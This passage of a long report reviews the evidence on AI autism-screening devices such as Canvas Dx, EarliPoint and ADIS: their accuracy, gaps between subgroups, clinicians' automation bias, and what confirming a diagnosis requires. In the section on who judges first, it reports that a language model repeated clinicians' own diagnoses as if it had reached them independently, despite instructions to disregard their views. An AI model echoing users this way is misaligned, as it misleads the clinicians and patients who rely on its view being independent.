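Of the study's 475 toddlers, 49 were autistic and 98 had a developmental or language delay without autism. The 40.6% figure excludes those 98 because it compares autistic children only with neurotypical ones. Including them would probably lower the figure.

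For boys, *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping* reports a positive predictive value of 48.5% in the study and 7.7% after adjustment for the general population. The adjustment implies that about 2% of children are autistic.

### When the experts aren't sure

All these figures measure agreement with experts, who can be wrong. If specialists misdiagnose 10 of 100 children, a perfect program would appear to make 10 mistakes, while a program that matched every specialist diagnosis, including the wrong ones, would score 100%.

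Experts are often unsure of their autism diagnoses. EarliTec's filing cites one study in which clinicians were completely certain of only 60% of their diagnoses, and another that found 29.5% uncertainty. EarliTec argues that its own uncertainty rate of 23.7% compares well with these figures. But the experts in its first trial were unsure about 140 of 475 toddlers, which is also 29.5%, so the second study is probably not an independent comparison.

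Excluding children with uncertain diagnoses makes a device look more accurate. According to *Digital Mental Health*, EarliPoint had a sensitivity of 71.0% and a specificity of 80.7% for all 475 toddlers, compared with 78.0% and 85.4% for the 335 whose diagnoses the experts were certain about. This implies that the device detected only a little over half of the autistic children whose diagnoses the experts were unsure about.

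Excluding children whose diagnosis would divide the experts leaves out those for whom a doctor would most like a second opinion. A paediatrician can't tell in advance which children these are, and the device will label many of them anyway. The case for excluding them is that nobody can judge whether a label is right without knowing the correct diagnosis.

The Canvas Dx trial kept children whose specialists disagreed and settled their diagnoses by majority vote. One specialist examined the child, a second watched a video of the examination, and a third decided if the first two disagreed. Every child therefore received a diagnosis, but a two-to-one decision counted as much as a unanimous one. Ko and colleagues required agreement for most of their videos and dropped those without it, which made the reference standard less ambiguous but the children less typical.

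Cognoa's analysis of its prescriptions has some data on how often qualified people disagree about hard cases. For 39 of the children without a label, the company knew the diagnosis of the clinician who had ordered the test, and it differed from the panel's in nine cases (23%). In six of the nine, the clinician diagnosed autism and the panel did not. Unlike the panel, the clinicians had met the children, so it isn't obvious who was right.

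### How wide autism should be

Experts also disagree about what the autism label should cover. In *Has Autism Spectrum Disorder Lost its Meaning Leading to Misdiagnosis?* (2026), Uta Frith, a psychologist whose work in the 1960s and 1970s shaped the modern understanding of autism, questions whether the category has become too wide. The National's *Has autism spectrum become too wide?* (2026) reports her concern that the present definition risks "confusion and misdiagnosis", since one diagnosis now covers people who need constant care and people who live independently.

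In *As definition of autism expands*, the Australian researchers Whitehouse, Uljarevic and Trembath (2026) write that three decades ago, clinicians mainly diagnosed autism in people with little spoken language and highly repetitive behaviour. They ask whether, now that the definition is broader, the people with the greatest needs get less attention.

The National Autistic Society's *Our response to Professor Dame Uta Frith's new paper* (2026) says that more people are seeking and receiving a diagnosis because awareness has grown. It calls proposals to divide autism into subtypes "entirely theoretical" and says they have no clinical value at present.

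Whichever side is right, the dispute matters for software because a model learns the boundary that clinicians used when they diagnosed the children in its training data. If clinicians later adopt a narrower definition, some of the model's correct labels become wrong without any change in the software or the children. For example, if a new definition excluded 10 of the 63 children whom Canvas Dx correctly labelled positive in its trial, the share of positive labels that were correct would fall from 81% to 68%. A wider definition would raise that share but turn some correct negatives into missed cases.

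Autism is a broad category, which also limits how much a family can learn from a correct label. "Positive for autism" can be correct for a four-year-old who doesn't speak and for one who talks fluently about trains all day, but the two need very different help. EarliPoint's indices of verbal and nonverbal ability partly distinguish such children.

### Girls, ethnic groups and languages

A device can work well on average but badly for a particular group. *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)*, a scoping review, found that reporting by demographic group was the weakest part of the research. The review identified SenseToKnow as the only tool with reported stable accuracy across sex, race and ethnicity.

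The app correctly flagged 10 of the 11 autistic Black children, but it also wrongly flagged 13 of the 28 neurotypical Black children, a specificity of 53.6%, compared with 82.7% for White children. The Black group was small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The study's summary accurately describes sensitivity as similar across groups but omits specificity, the measure that differed most. In a screening programme, a gap like this would send many more Black families to unnecessary evaluations.

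Megerian and colleagues found no significant differences in Canvas Dx's results by sex, race, income or parents' education, but the trial was too small to rule out large ones. It included 56 children whose parents described them as Black only, and at the average rate about 18 of them would have received a label. The developers call for larger studies to confirm the finding in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Support Efficient and Early Autism Diagnosis*. Routine use won't show whether it holds across race and income, because Cognoa doesn't collect that information when doctors prescribe the device.

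In the trial, 8 of the 20 positive labels for girls were wrong, compared with 7 of 58 for boys, according to a breakdown that Cognoa published later. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2 times in 100. It could still be due to chance, because there were several groups and measures to compare. But the difference was in the same direction in the first 254 prescriptions, where 5 of 35 positive labels for girls were wrong, compared with 4 of about 84 for boys. Clinicians worry most about software that overlooks autistic girls, but Canvas Dx correctly identified nearly all the autistic girls who received a label. It seems to be weaker at ruling out autism in girls who have some other condition.

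There is less evidence on this for EarliPoint. According to the scoping review, the tool's later study group was more diverse than its first, but the researchers did not report accuracy for each subgroup.

Almost no studies report accuracy by language. The main Canvas Dx trial couldn't, because it required English. The Missouri study accepted families who spoke English or Spanish, but Sohl and colleagues don't give separate results for the Spanish speakers. Language could affect accuracy. A translated question may suggest a different behaviour to a parent, and an analyst who knows only English may mistake a child's real words in another language for babble when watching a home video. A device that relies on eye movements avoids some of these problems, though a child who doesn't understand the speech in a video may watch it differently.

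### Children outside the evidence

The accuracy figures don't apply to children whom the trials excluded. Besides the deaf and blind children, and those with epilepsy, fragile X syndrome or a history of neglect, the Canvas Dx trial left out children with:

- Rett syndrome, an unusually small head or major physical signs of a genetic condition
- exposure to alcohol or other harmful substances before birth
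- a physical impairment that affects the use of their hands
- a brain injury or malformation that needed surgery or long-term medication
- suspected hallucinations or childhood schizophrenia

Several of these conditions are more common among autistic children than among others, so the trial left out many children with complex needs. In Missouri, the doctors could also exclude a child if they thought another condition would interfere with the assessment. After the first visit, 9 of the 109 children were ineligible for various reasons.

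Families also needed a smartphone and had to agree to be filmed for the trial. The results therefore don't represent parents who share an old phone with relatives or don't want strangers to watch their child at home. Older children aren't represented either. Canvas Dx is for children under six and EarliPoint for children under eight, so a nine-year-old whose difficulties became obvious only at school is too old for both.

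## Whether clinicians catch wrong AI labels

People who would let software propose diagnoses rely on clinicians to notice the wrong ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether clinicians do this with Canvas Dx or EarliPoint by showing them labels the researchers knew were wrong. The Missouri doctors had seen the software's output before they agreed with it. The best evidence comes from one small experiment with autism records and several larger ones in other branches of medicine.

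### Accepting too much and accepting too little

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a paediatrician hears that a boy shares jokes with his sister and pretends to cook for her, but diagnoses autism because the label is positive. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the software didn't prompt them to, as when a doctor reads "negative for autism" and never orders a hearing test.

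The opposite problem is undue dismissal, when a clinician rejects correct advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors judging images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer of the gullet. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even though the AI agreed with it. In autism assessment, a doctor might dismiss a correct positive label because a girl makes eye contact, which would delay the diagnosis that the device was supposed to speed up.

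Clinicians vary a lot in whether they rely on AI too much or too little. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists classify skin lesions with AI advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that these dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but mostly trusted themselves. By contrast, participants in that paper's own pilot study, most of whom were nurses, trusted the wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

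### The ADIS experiment

Leroy and colleagues ran the only experiment on autism. They tested ADIS, the program that underlines possible signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis, with 21 people recruited through two American universities, 11 of whom had completed their medical training. Each participant read the real, anonymised records of four children, two with ADIS switched on and two as plain text, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. The team compared the 84 decisions with an expert reviewer's earlier verdicts on whether the children were autistic. The team deliberately included two children about whom ADIS was wrong, and didn't tell the participants.

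Participants were right in 57% of decisions with ADIS and 67% without it. The gap is four decisions out of 42 and isn't statistically significant.

| Correct decisions | ADIS off | ADIS on and right | ADIS on and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 13 of 20 (65%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Trained clinicians | 15 of 22 (68%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| All | 28 of 42 (67%) | 20 of 32 (63%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

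The middle column is almost as discouraging as the zero, which has attracted the most attention. A correct suggestion barely helped the trainees, and the trained clinicians did worse with one than with no suggestion. Overall, participants went against ADIS in 40% of cases when it was wrong and 38% when it was right, so they hardly distinguished between its good and bad suggestions. To improve on software that is right 80% of the time, they would have needed to go against it more than four times as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

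Participants also rated their confidence, which the team scored from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident). The average was 1.33 with ADIS and 1.09 without. Nearly all of the increase came from the trainees, whose average rose from 0.70 to 1.15. Participants were no less confident when the ADIS suggestion was wrong (an average of 1.40) than when it was right (1.31).

Leroy and colleagues write in their discussion that participants were "significantly more confident" with ADIS, but the p-value was .058, just above the usual .05 threshold. In their results section, they call the difference a trend, which is fairer, though they misprint the p-value as 0.58.

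The trainees' success rate of zero comes from four people, two for each of the two children. Zero out of 4 is compatible with a true success rate as high as 60%, which is close to what trainees managed without ADIS. The two children may also have been hard to judge, because software tends to make mistakes on confusing records, and those records confuse people too.

One of the two cases was also flawed because the team had meant to remove any mention of a diagnosis but left in a sentence saying that the child, "River", had autism. ADIS suggested that River was not autistic. Two of the six participants who saw that suggestion got the case right, compared with three of the six who read the notes without it. The suggestion may have led one or two people to the wrong answer. But half of those without ADIS also missed or disregarded the written diagnosis, so some participants may have skimmed the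 file.

The participants were also deciding on a referral, which requires less evidence than a diagnosis. A careful doctor may refer a child with a few worrying signs who turns out not to be autistic, and the study counted that as an error. No participant could question a parent or meet the child. The experiment is a reasonable warning about trainees, but it can't show how often a practising paediatrician would sign a wrong diagnosis.

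### Larger experiments in other fields

Researchers in Pakistan tested this more directly by planting errors in AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Their diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the physicians whose advice had no errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Both groups had error-free advice on the other three cases, so the difference on the three cases with errors was probably closer to twice that. About 70% of participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

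That trial had no group working without AI, so it measured the harm from bad advice but not the benefit of good advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both. It gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 exam-style questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw answers from CORA, a language-model system that cites passages from textbooks and guidelines, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

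The study's published counts also allow a split by whether CORA was right:

| Physician's answer correct | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing CORA | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| After seeing CORA | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

When physicians had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, they kept their own in 31 of 48 cases, or about two-thirds, so they did not defer to it blindly. But the top row shows that the physicians were already weaker on the questions CORA got wrong. The same things make a case hard for both, so a reviewer is least able to help on the cases where the software most needs correcting.

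Software can also get worse over time, for instance when a clinic starts to see different patients. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a decline with 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

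Participants' own accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. When the AI was always wrong, they still overruled it more often than not, but they did worse than participants who judged the same sounds unaided. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had deteriorated, and 18 said so when asked directly. Those who judged each sound before seeing the AI's answer also became less confident in their first judgments, though these were as accurate as before, so they seem to have doubted themselves sooner than they doubted the AI.

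Less experienced people usually gain more from good advice and lose more from bad advice. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, students' accuracy rose by 13 points when the AI was right and fell by almost 10 when it was wrong, compared with a fall of about 5 points across all participants. Experience gives only partial protection. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions impaired the performance of radiologists at every level, including the most senior.

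The most reassuring result comes from a pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (about 2%). Only 32 observations became less accurate after pathologists used the AI, and in 12 of those the pathologists had adopted its mistake. Automation bias does little damage when the software is rarely wrong, but EarliPoint's labels are wrong about eight times as often as that system's.

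### How far this carries over to behaviour

These experiments used heart sounds lasting seconds and written cases that took minutes. A clinician assessing a child has a history, an observation and usually a second visit, any of which could contradict a wrong label. Errors should therefore be easier to catch in child assessment, at least for a clinician who collects the evidence before looking at the label.

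Other differences may make wrong labels harder to catch in developmental assessment. A dermatologist can send a mole to the laboratory, but no test will later prove an autism label wrong, so a paediatrician may never learn which labels to distrust. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites findings that automation bias is stronger in ambiguous cases, under time pressure, and when the software makes acceptance the default. A general paediatrician assessing a late-talking toddler in a busy clinic faces at least the first two conditions.

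*Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) is the study whose participants are closest in profession to clinicians who assess child development. Mental-health professionals and psychology students saw a mock AI system's recommendations for assessing patients and deciding how urgently each needed help. They trusted and accepted the advice more when it matched their own first diagnosis. When it didn't match, participants who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of it.

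If developmental clinicians behave the same way, they will question a label that surprises them but accept a wrong one that fits their first impression. This is a particular concern with Canvas Dx, because its score depends partly on the doctor's own answers.

As in the experiments, clinicians assessing autism probably catch some wrong AI labels, miss many, and miss more when they are inexperienced. The percentages from the experiments shouldn't be applied to autism, though. For ADHD and language disorders, there isn't even a small study like the one on ADIS.

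### Explanations often persuade more than they inform

In experiments, explaining an AI's recommendations to clinicians has mostly not helped them see where it went wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm. In another study it describes, explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, although some of the explanations contained errors. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

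Chanda and colleagues' results suggest how this happens. Their physicians rated whether each passage that CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and none of its citations seemed to support its answer, physicians who had first answered correctly kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which citations looked convincing. Their explanation, which is plausible, is that physicians often didn't notice when a passage was about the right disease but didn't show that the answer was correct.

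The same problem exists in autism assessment. A report might list three moments in a home video when a girl didn't turn to her name and link each one to a DSM-5 criterion. Every entry could be accurate even if she didn't turn because she was deaf. ADIS's underlining is an explanation of this kind, and it didn't prevent the trainees' errors.

Explanations help clinicians catch obvious mistakes, such as counting attendance at a special preschool as a sign of autism. Plausible mistakes are harder to catch, and a fluent explanation makes them more convincing.

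### What long use does to skill

A clinician who relies on software for years may also get worse at making judgments without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of doctors who began using AI routinely. In the procedures they still did without it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before they began using AI.

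That is a loss of about a fifth, but the study only compared the periods before and after. The patients or the workload may also have changed, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal, not proof.

Nobody seems to have looked for the same effect in developmental assessment. It would matter there because doctors still have to diagnose the children the devices leave unlabeled, who are usually the hardest cases. If doctors stop working through the clear cases themselves, they will get less practice for the unclear ones.

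### Recording a judgment before seeing the label

The most popular remedy is to make clinicians write down their own diagnosis before the software shows its label, so that they don't anchor on it. In some experiments, forcing lay people to think first reduced their over-reliance on AI, though they disliked the designs that worked best.

Results with doctors have been disappointing. Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half of their participants to judge each heart sound before seeing the AI's answer. This didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the group that judged first was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted that the group that judged first would do better.

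In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if the clinician or the AI analyses a case first. Seventy American clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4 each analysed written cases, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first and 75% without AI. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the test that matter most in practice, clinicians who saw the AI's view first scored about 9 points higher than those who went first.

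One reason may be that clinicians also influence the AI. When clinicians gave the AI their own three diagnoses along with the case, its supposedly independent list included all three in 48% of sampled cases, even though it had instructions to disregard their views. When the AI went first, this happened in 3%. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises the same concern, that a model may repeat a clinician's opinion as if it had reached it independently. A language model used in a child's assessment therefore shouldn't receive the clinician's opinion before it gives its own.

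On current evidence, judging a case before seeing the AI's output doesn't reliably help doctors catch errors. It is still worth doing because it may preserve diagnostic skill, as Schlicker and colleagues suggest, and because it leaves a record of the clinician's initial judgment, which the Missouri study lacked.

### Showing how uncertain the software is

This remedy has the best experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports an experiment in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each score averaged ratings from three language models from different families. The physicians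 who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% range 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one worked. The traffic light was probably also unusually accurate, because other language models can often detect an error inserted into a medical recommendation. They would be less useful for catching a naturally occurring error in an autism label if they were all given the same unrepresentative three minutes of video.

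Both devices already show some uncertainty, through "indeterminate" and "borderline" results, but they present the remaining labels as equally reliable. A doctor might check a positive label more carefully if it came with a note that the score was close to the cut-off, or that the device's positive labels have been wrong more often for girls than for boys. Leroy and colleagues are adding certainty cues to ADIS. They cite an experiment in which such cues helped pharmacists check mock prescriptions, but they haven't yet tested the cues on clinicians assessing autism.

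Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught a wrong AI label. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an eye-care study in which clinicians became more confident after talking to an AI, even when it had led them from a right answer to a wrong one. The rise in confidence was unjustified in about a third of cases.

### Having a second reader check a sample

A service could have a second clinician diagnose some of the children without seeing the label or the first clinician's decision. None of these experiments tested this, so the case for it is based on arithmetic.

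Suppose a service confirms 200 labels a year, and the clinicians miss 20 wrong ones. A second reader who assesses every tenth child will see about two of the 20, so the check doesn't protect the other 18 families. It can, however, reveal that something has changed. If the second reader usually disagrees with one confirmed label in 20 and then disagrees with five in 20, the service knows it has to investigate. Individual doctors are bad at noticing such changes, as the heart-sound experiment showed, and Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should share the job of monitoring.

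Breast screening is a partial comparison because two radiologists normally read every scan in countries such as Sweden. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. This is impressive evidence for AI in mammography, but it doesn't show whether a second reader would catch errors that the first had accepted from the software.

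Having a second specialist review an autism assessment would also cost far more than having a second reader check a scan. The cheapest workable option is probably for the second specialist to watch a recording of the assessment, as in the main Canvas Dx trial.

### Training the users

Leroy and colleagues conclude that clinicians need training in how AI works and fails, but they didn't test whether it helps. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Even so, the planted errors misled them. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

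Being cautious about AI in general doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some fictitious patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them. It made no difference how reliable they thought the AI was or how they felt about AI in general.

A warning that states how often the AI is wrong may work better. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute had 175 students look for an invented disease in pictures of tissue, with help from an AI that made mistakes. Some students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some read that it was right 80% of the time, and some read neither. The first two messages contain the same information, but the one about errors did more to protect students from the AI's bias. Device makers could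 apply this finding at no cost by adding "about one in five of these is wrong" to a positive result, instead of the share that are right. Whether this would work on experienced doctors is unknown.

Training in autism is probably more useful than training in AI. In both the ADIS and radiography experiments, people with more clinical training coped better with wrong advice. Knowing how deafness or anxiety can look like autism also gives a clinician grounds to question a label, which a course on language models doesn't. This is still an inference, because no experiment has randomly assigned doctors to autism training and then shown them wrong labels.

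### Total error with and without the tool

Supporters of AI labels can fairly say that the software is being held to an unfair standard, because clinicians also make mistakes on their own. Participants in the ADIS experiment got a third of their decisions wrong without any software. Human advice misleads doctors too. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy whether it supposedly came from an AI or a radiologist. A referral letter with the words "likely autistic" can anchor a paediatrician as much as any device can. On this argument, the number of children who end up with the wrong diagnosis, with and without the tool, matters more than the number of wrong labels that clinicians fail to catch.

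AI support often reduces clinicians' total error. Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues gave 215 wrong answers alone and 128 after seeing CORA's output. A right answer from CORA raised their accuracy by about 16 points, and a wrong one lowered it by about 18. If those effects stayed the same, CORA would reduce total error as long as it was right more than about 53% of the time. EarliPoint's labels, which are right about 81% of the time, would be well above that threshold.

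But these effects may change with the AI's accuracy. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians using the AI already did worse than unaided physicians when it was right 60% of the time. The benefit also depends on how accurate clinicians are without the AI. A specialist who is right about nine children in ten can gain much less from EarliPoint than a dermatologist who is right on seven questions in ten can gain from CORA.

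For autism, the only direct comparison, by Leroy and colleagues, slightly favors working without the tool. The test was arguably unfair to ADIS, which was wrong in 10 of the 42 decisions it assisted, far more often than in its earlier evaluation on whole records. Even if ADIS were wrong only 3% of the time and participants reacted to it as they did in the experiment, they would be right in about 62% of decisions (0.97 × 62.5% + 0.03 × 40%), still below the 67% they managed without it. With so few decisions, that gap could be chance, and a tool whose labels are more accurate than ADIS's sentence markings might do better. But supporters can't yet point to an autism study in which the total number of errors fell.

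Error counts also don't show how the errors are distributed. Different doctors make different mistakes, so a family that doubts a diagnosis has a reasonable chance of getting a better answer from someone else. If both doctors use the same software, a child it mislabels may get the same wrong label twice, and the second will seem to confirm the first.

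## What confirmation and referral have to include

A positive label from Canvas Dx becomes a diagnosis only when a clinician agrees with it. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan's *Digital Health Technologies* (2024) states that a positive result means the child has autism "if the healthcare professional confirms" that the child meets the diagnostic criteria. Confirmation has to involve more than reading the output and finding it plausible, because a professional who does only that will probably miss many wrong labels.

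### What the clinician has to do

*Autism spectrum disorder in under 19s* (2011), a guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), lists what every autism assessment should include. MCPAP (2024), a Massachusetts programme that advises primary care doctors on children's mental health, gives a similar list adapted from the American Academy of Pediatrics. The American list is stricter in two respects. It requires a structured observation, where NICE only asks clinicians to consider an autism-specific tool, and it requires hearing and vision tests if the child hasn't had them. Under both, clinicians should not base a diagnosis on just one tool.

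Canvas Dx supplies some of what these lists require, but the clinician still has to do the rest:

| Part of the assessment | What Canvas Dx supplies | What the clinician still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| History | A parent's multiple-choice answers | Ask when each behaviour began, and about birth, illness, family and home life |
| Observation | An analyst's ratings of two home videos | Watch and play with the child |
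| DSM-5 criteria | In newer versions, a report matching behaviours to criteria | Decide whether the child meets each one, including early onset and impairment |
| Physical examination | Nothing | Examine the child |
| Hearing and vision | Nothing | Obtain test results |
| Other explanations | Nothing | Consider each one and investigate where needed |

In the physical examination, NICE asks the clinician to check the child's skin under an ultraviolet lamp for signs of neurofibromatosis and tuberous sclerosis, two genetic conditions linked to autism. The clinician also looks for an unusually large or small head and for injuries, since maltreatment can affect behaviour.

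Hearing needs a proper test because a partial loss is easy to miss. Bennett, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI Acceptance in Healthcare and ‘Glue Ear’ Diagnosis* that glue ear, a build-up of fluid behind the eardrum, often causes no pain or fever and can come and go. A child who passed a newborn hearing test may therefore hear poorly at two. *Evaluation of a hearing assessment protocol for children* describes how one American medical centre usually books a 45-minute hearing test before a child's autism or speech evaluation. But finding a hearing loss doesn't rule out autism, and NICE warns clinicians not to assume that early hearing difficulties explain a language delay.

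Clinicians also have to distinguish autism from other conditions. According to *Unveiling autism spectrum disorder for the pediatrician*, a child with a language disorder usually still points, gestures and shares attention, and a child with selective mutism communicates normally in some settings. If a four-year-old generally functions like a two-year-old, the clinician should compare the child's social skills with a two-year-old's. *Latest clinical frontiers related to autism diagnostic strategies* explains that DSM-5 supports an autism diagnosis in such a child only if social communication lags behind the rest of the child's development. A child can also have both autism and another condition. In one group of 42,569 autistic people, 74% had at least one other condition and 35% had ADHD, so a clinician who finds ADHD still has to consider autism.

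MCPAP suggests recording the evidence under each of the seven DSM-5 criteria. An entry for repetitive behaviour might read: "Lined up jar lids for most of the visit and cried when I moved one. Mother sees this daily. Nursery has not noticed it." NICE advises gathering more information when accounts differ, so this entry would justify a call or visit to the nursery. The clinician then explains why the child does or doesn't meet the criteria and whether another diagnosis fits better.

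When software has proposed a label, the clinician should also record the opinion they held before seeing it, the device's result, and their reasons for agreeing or disagreeing, though neither list includes these items.

Confirming ADHD requires reports from both home and school, since a child may concentrate well during a short computer test but struggle all day in class. For a suspected language disorder, a speech and language therapist should test what the child understands as well as what the child says. A bilingual child needs an assessment that covers both languages, because limited English alone isn't a disorder.

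### Four outcomes for one child

Leo, an invented example, is an American boy aged two and a half. He says about ten words, often ignores his name and spends long stretches lining up jar lids. His mother raises this at a check-up. The paediatrician books a hearing test, refers Leo to the public early-intervention programme, puts him on a specialist's waiting list and prescribes Canvas Dx, all on the same day.

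The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Autism Spectrum Disorder Resources for Pediatricians* tells doctors not to wait for an autism diagnosis before getting a child help. If the paediatrician waited for the device's result before making the referrals and the device gave no label, Leo would have lost those weeks. The paediatrician can cancel the specialist appointment later if Leo doesn't need it.

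The six-week follow-up in this table comes from NICE. The other times are suggested targets.

| Outcome | Who acts next | How soon | What the family hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive label, doctor agrees | The paediatrician writes a report and refers Leo for therapy | Report within two weeks, follow-up within six | Leo is autistic, what that means for him, and what the diagnosis rests on |
| Negative label, mother still worried | The paediatrician arranges a speech and language evaluation and keeps Leo's place with the specialist | Referral that day, another check in three months | Autism is less likely, but the result doesn't explain why he says so little |
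| No label | The paediatrician, if trained to diagnose autism, or else the specialist | The paediatrician books a full evaluation or chases the referral that day | The software couldn't tell, which doesn't mean Leo is "slightly autistic" |
| Positive label, doctor disagrees | An ear specialist treats Leo's hearing, then the paediatrician reassesses him | Ear referral that day, reassessment about three months after treatment | What the software suggested, why the doctor disagrees, and how to get a second opinion |

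Before accepting a positive label, the paediatrician should have the child's hearing result. NICE recommends explaining the findings to the parents in person, without delay, and giving them a written report with reasons. The paediatrician should also discuss the chance of autism in brothers and sisters. At the follow-up visit, the parents can ask questions they have thought of since.

If Leo's label is negative and his mother is still worried, the danger is that his doctor will simply reassure her. *Failure points in the early autism identification pathway* (Kurmashev and Karaieva, 2026) describes a survey covering 1,420 autistic American children. Those whose doctors had responded to parents' worries with reassurance or a wait-and-see approach had longer delays before diagnosis. Leo's mother is also probably right that something is wrong, since most children with negative labels in the main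 Canvas Dx trial had another developmental condition.

A later check can find autistic children whom earlier checks missed. Kurmashev and Karaieva review an Australian study of 13,511 children in which developmental checks between 12 and 24 months identified about 62% of the autistic children. Adding a check at 42 months raised this to an estimated 96%. But if Leo starts losing words he used to say, he shouldn't wait for the three-month check, because NICE recommends referring a child under three who loses language or social skills straight to an autism team.

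If the device gives no label, a doctor trained like those in the Missouri study can still diagnose Leo. A doctor without that training has learned little from the device and needs to refer him to the specialist.

Suppose the hearing test finds glue ear and a moderate hearing loss. In the clinic, Leo points to a toy bus and looks round to see whether his mother has noticed. The paediatrician rejects the device's positive result for autism but records it, noting that Leo shares attention and gestures well and that poor hearing may explain why he ignores his name. Leo still needs to be assessed again after treatment, because he may be both autistic and hard of hearing.

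Leo's mother may think the device was right, especially if he needed an autism diagnosis to get therapy paid for. NICE lists disagreement with parents as a reason to consider a second opinion. The second opinion should come from another clinician who examines Leo, ideally before reading the device's label or the first doctor's conclusion.

### Who may confirm a label

American paediatricians can diagnose autism under their ordinary medical licence. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Diagnosing Autism Spectrum Disorder (ASD) by Primary Care Pediatricians* argues that insurers should accept these diagnoses without demanding extra training, provided the doctor understands the criteria. The academy's resource page is more cautious and refers to primary care providers "with requisite training". Both positions make sense for ordinary diagnosis, but a doctor checking software needs enough experience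 to disagree with it.

General paediatricians should still send some children directly to specialists. MCPAP's examples include children with known hearing or vision impairment, significant cognitive or movement delay, psychiatric symptoms, or a history of premature birth or trauma. The evidence for Canvas Dx also does not cover several of these groups.

In England, NICE recommends a team that includes a paediatrician or child psychiatrist, a speech and language therapist, and a psychologist. Having a single family doctor confirm a label wouldn't meet that recommendation.

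Most American families still first hear an autism diagnosis from someone other than their primary care provider. *Pediatric autism identification in primary care from 2013 to 2023* found that this has started to change since 2018, particularly for Hispanic and low-income families.

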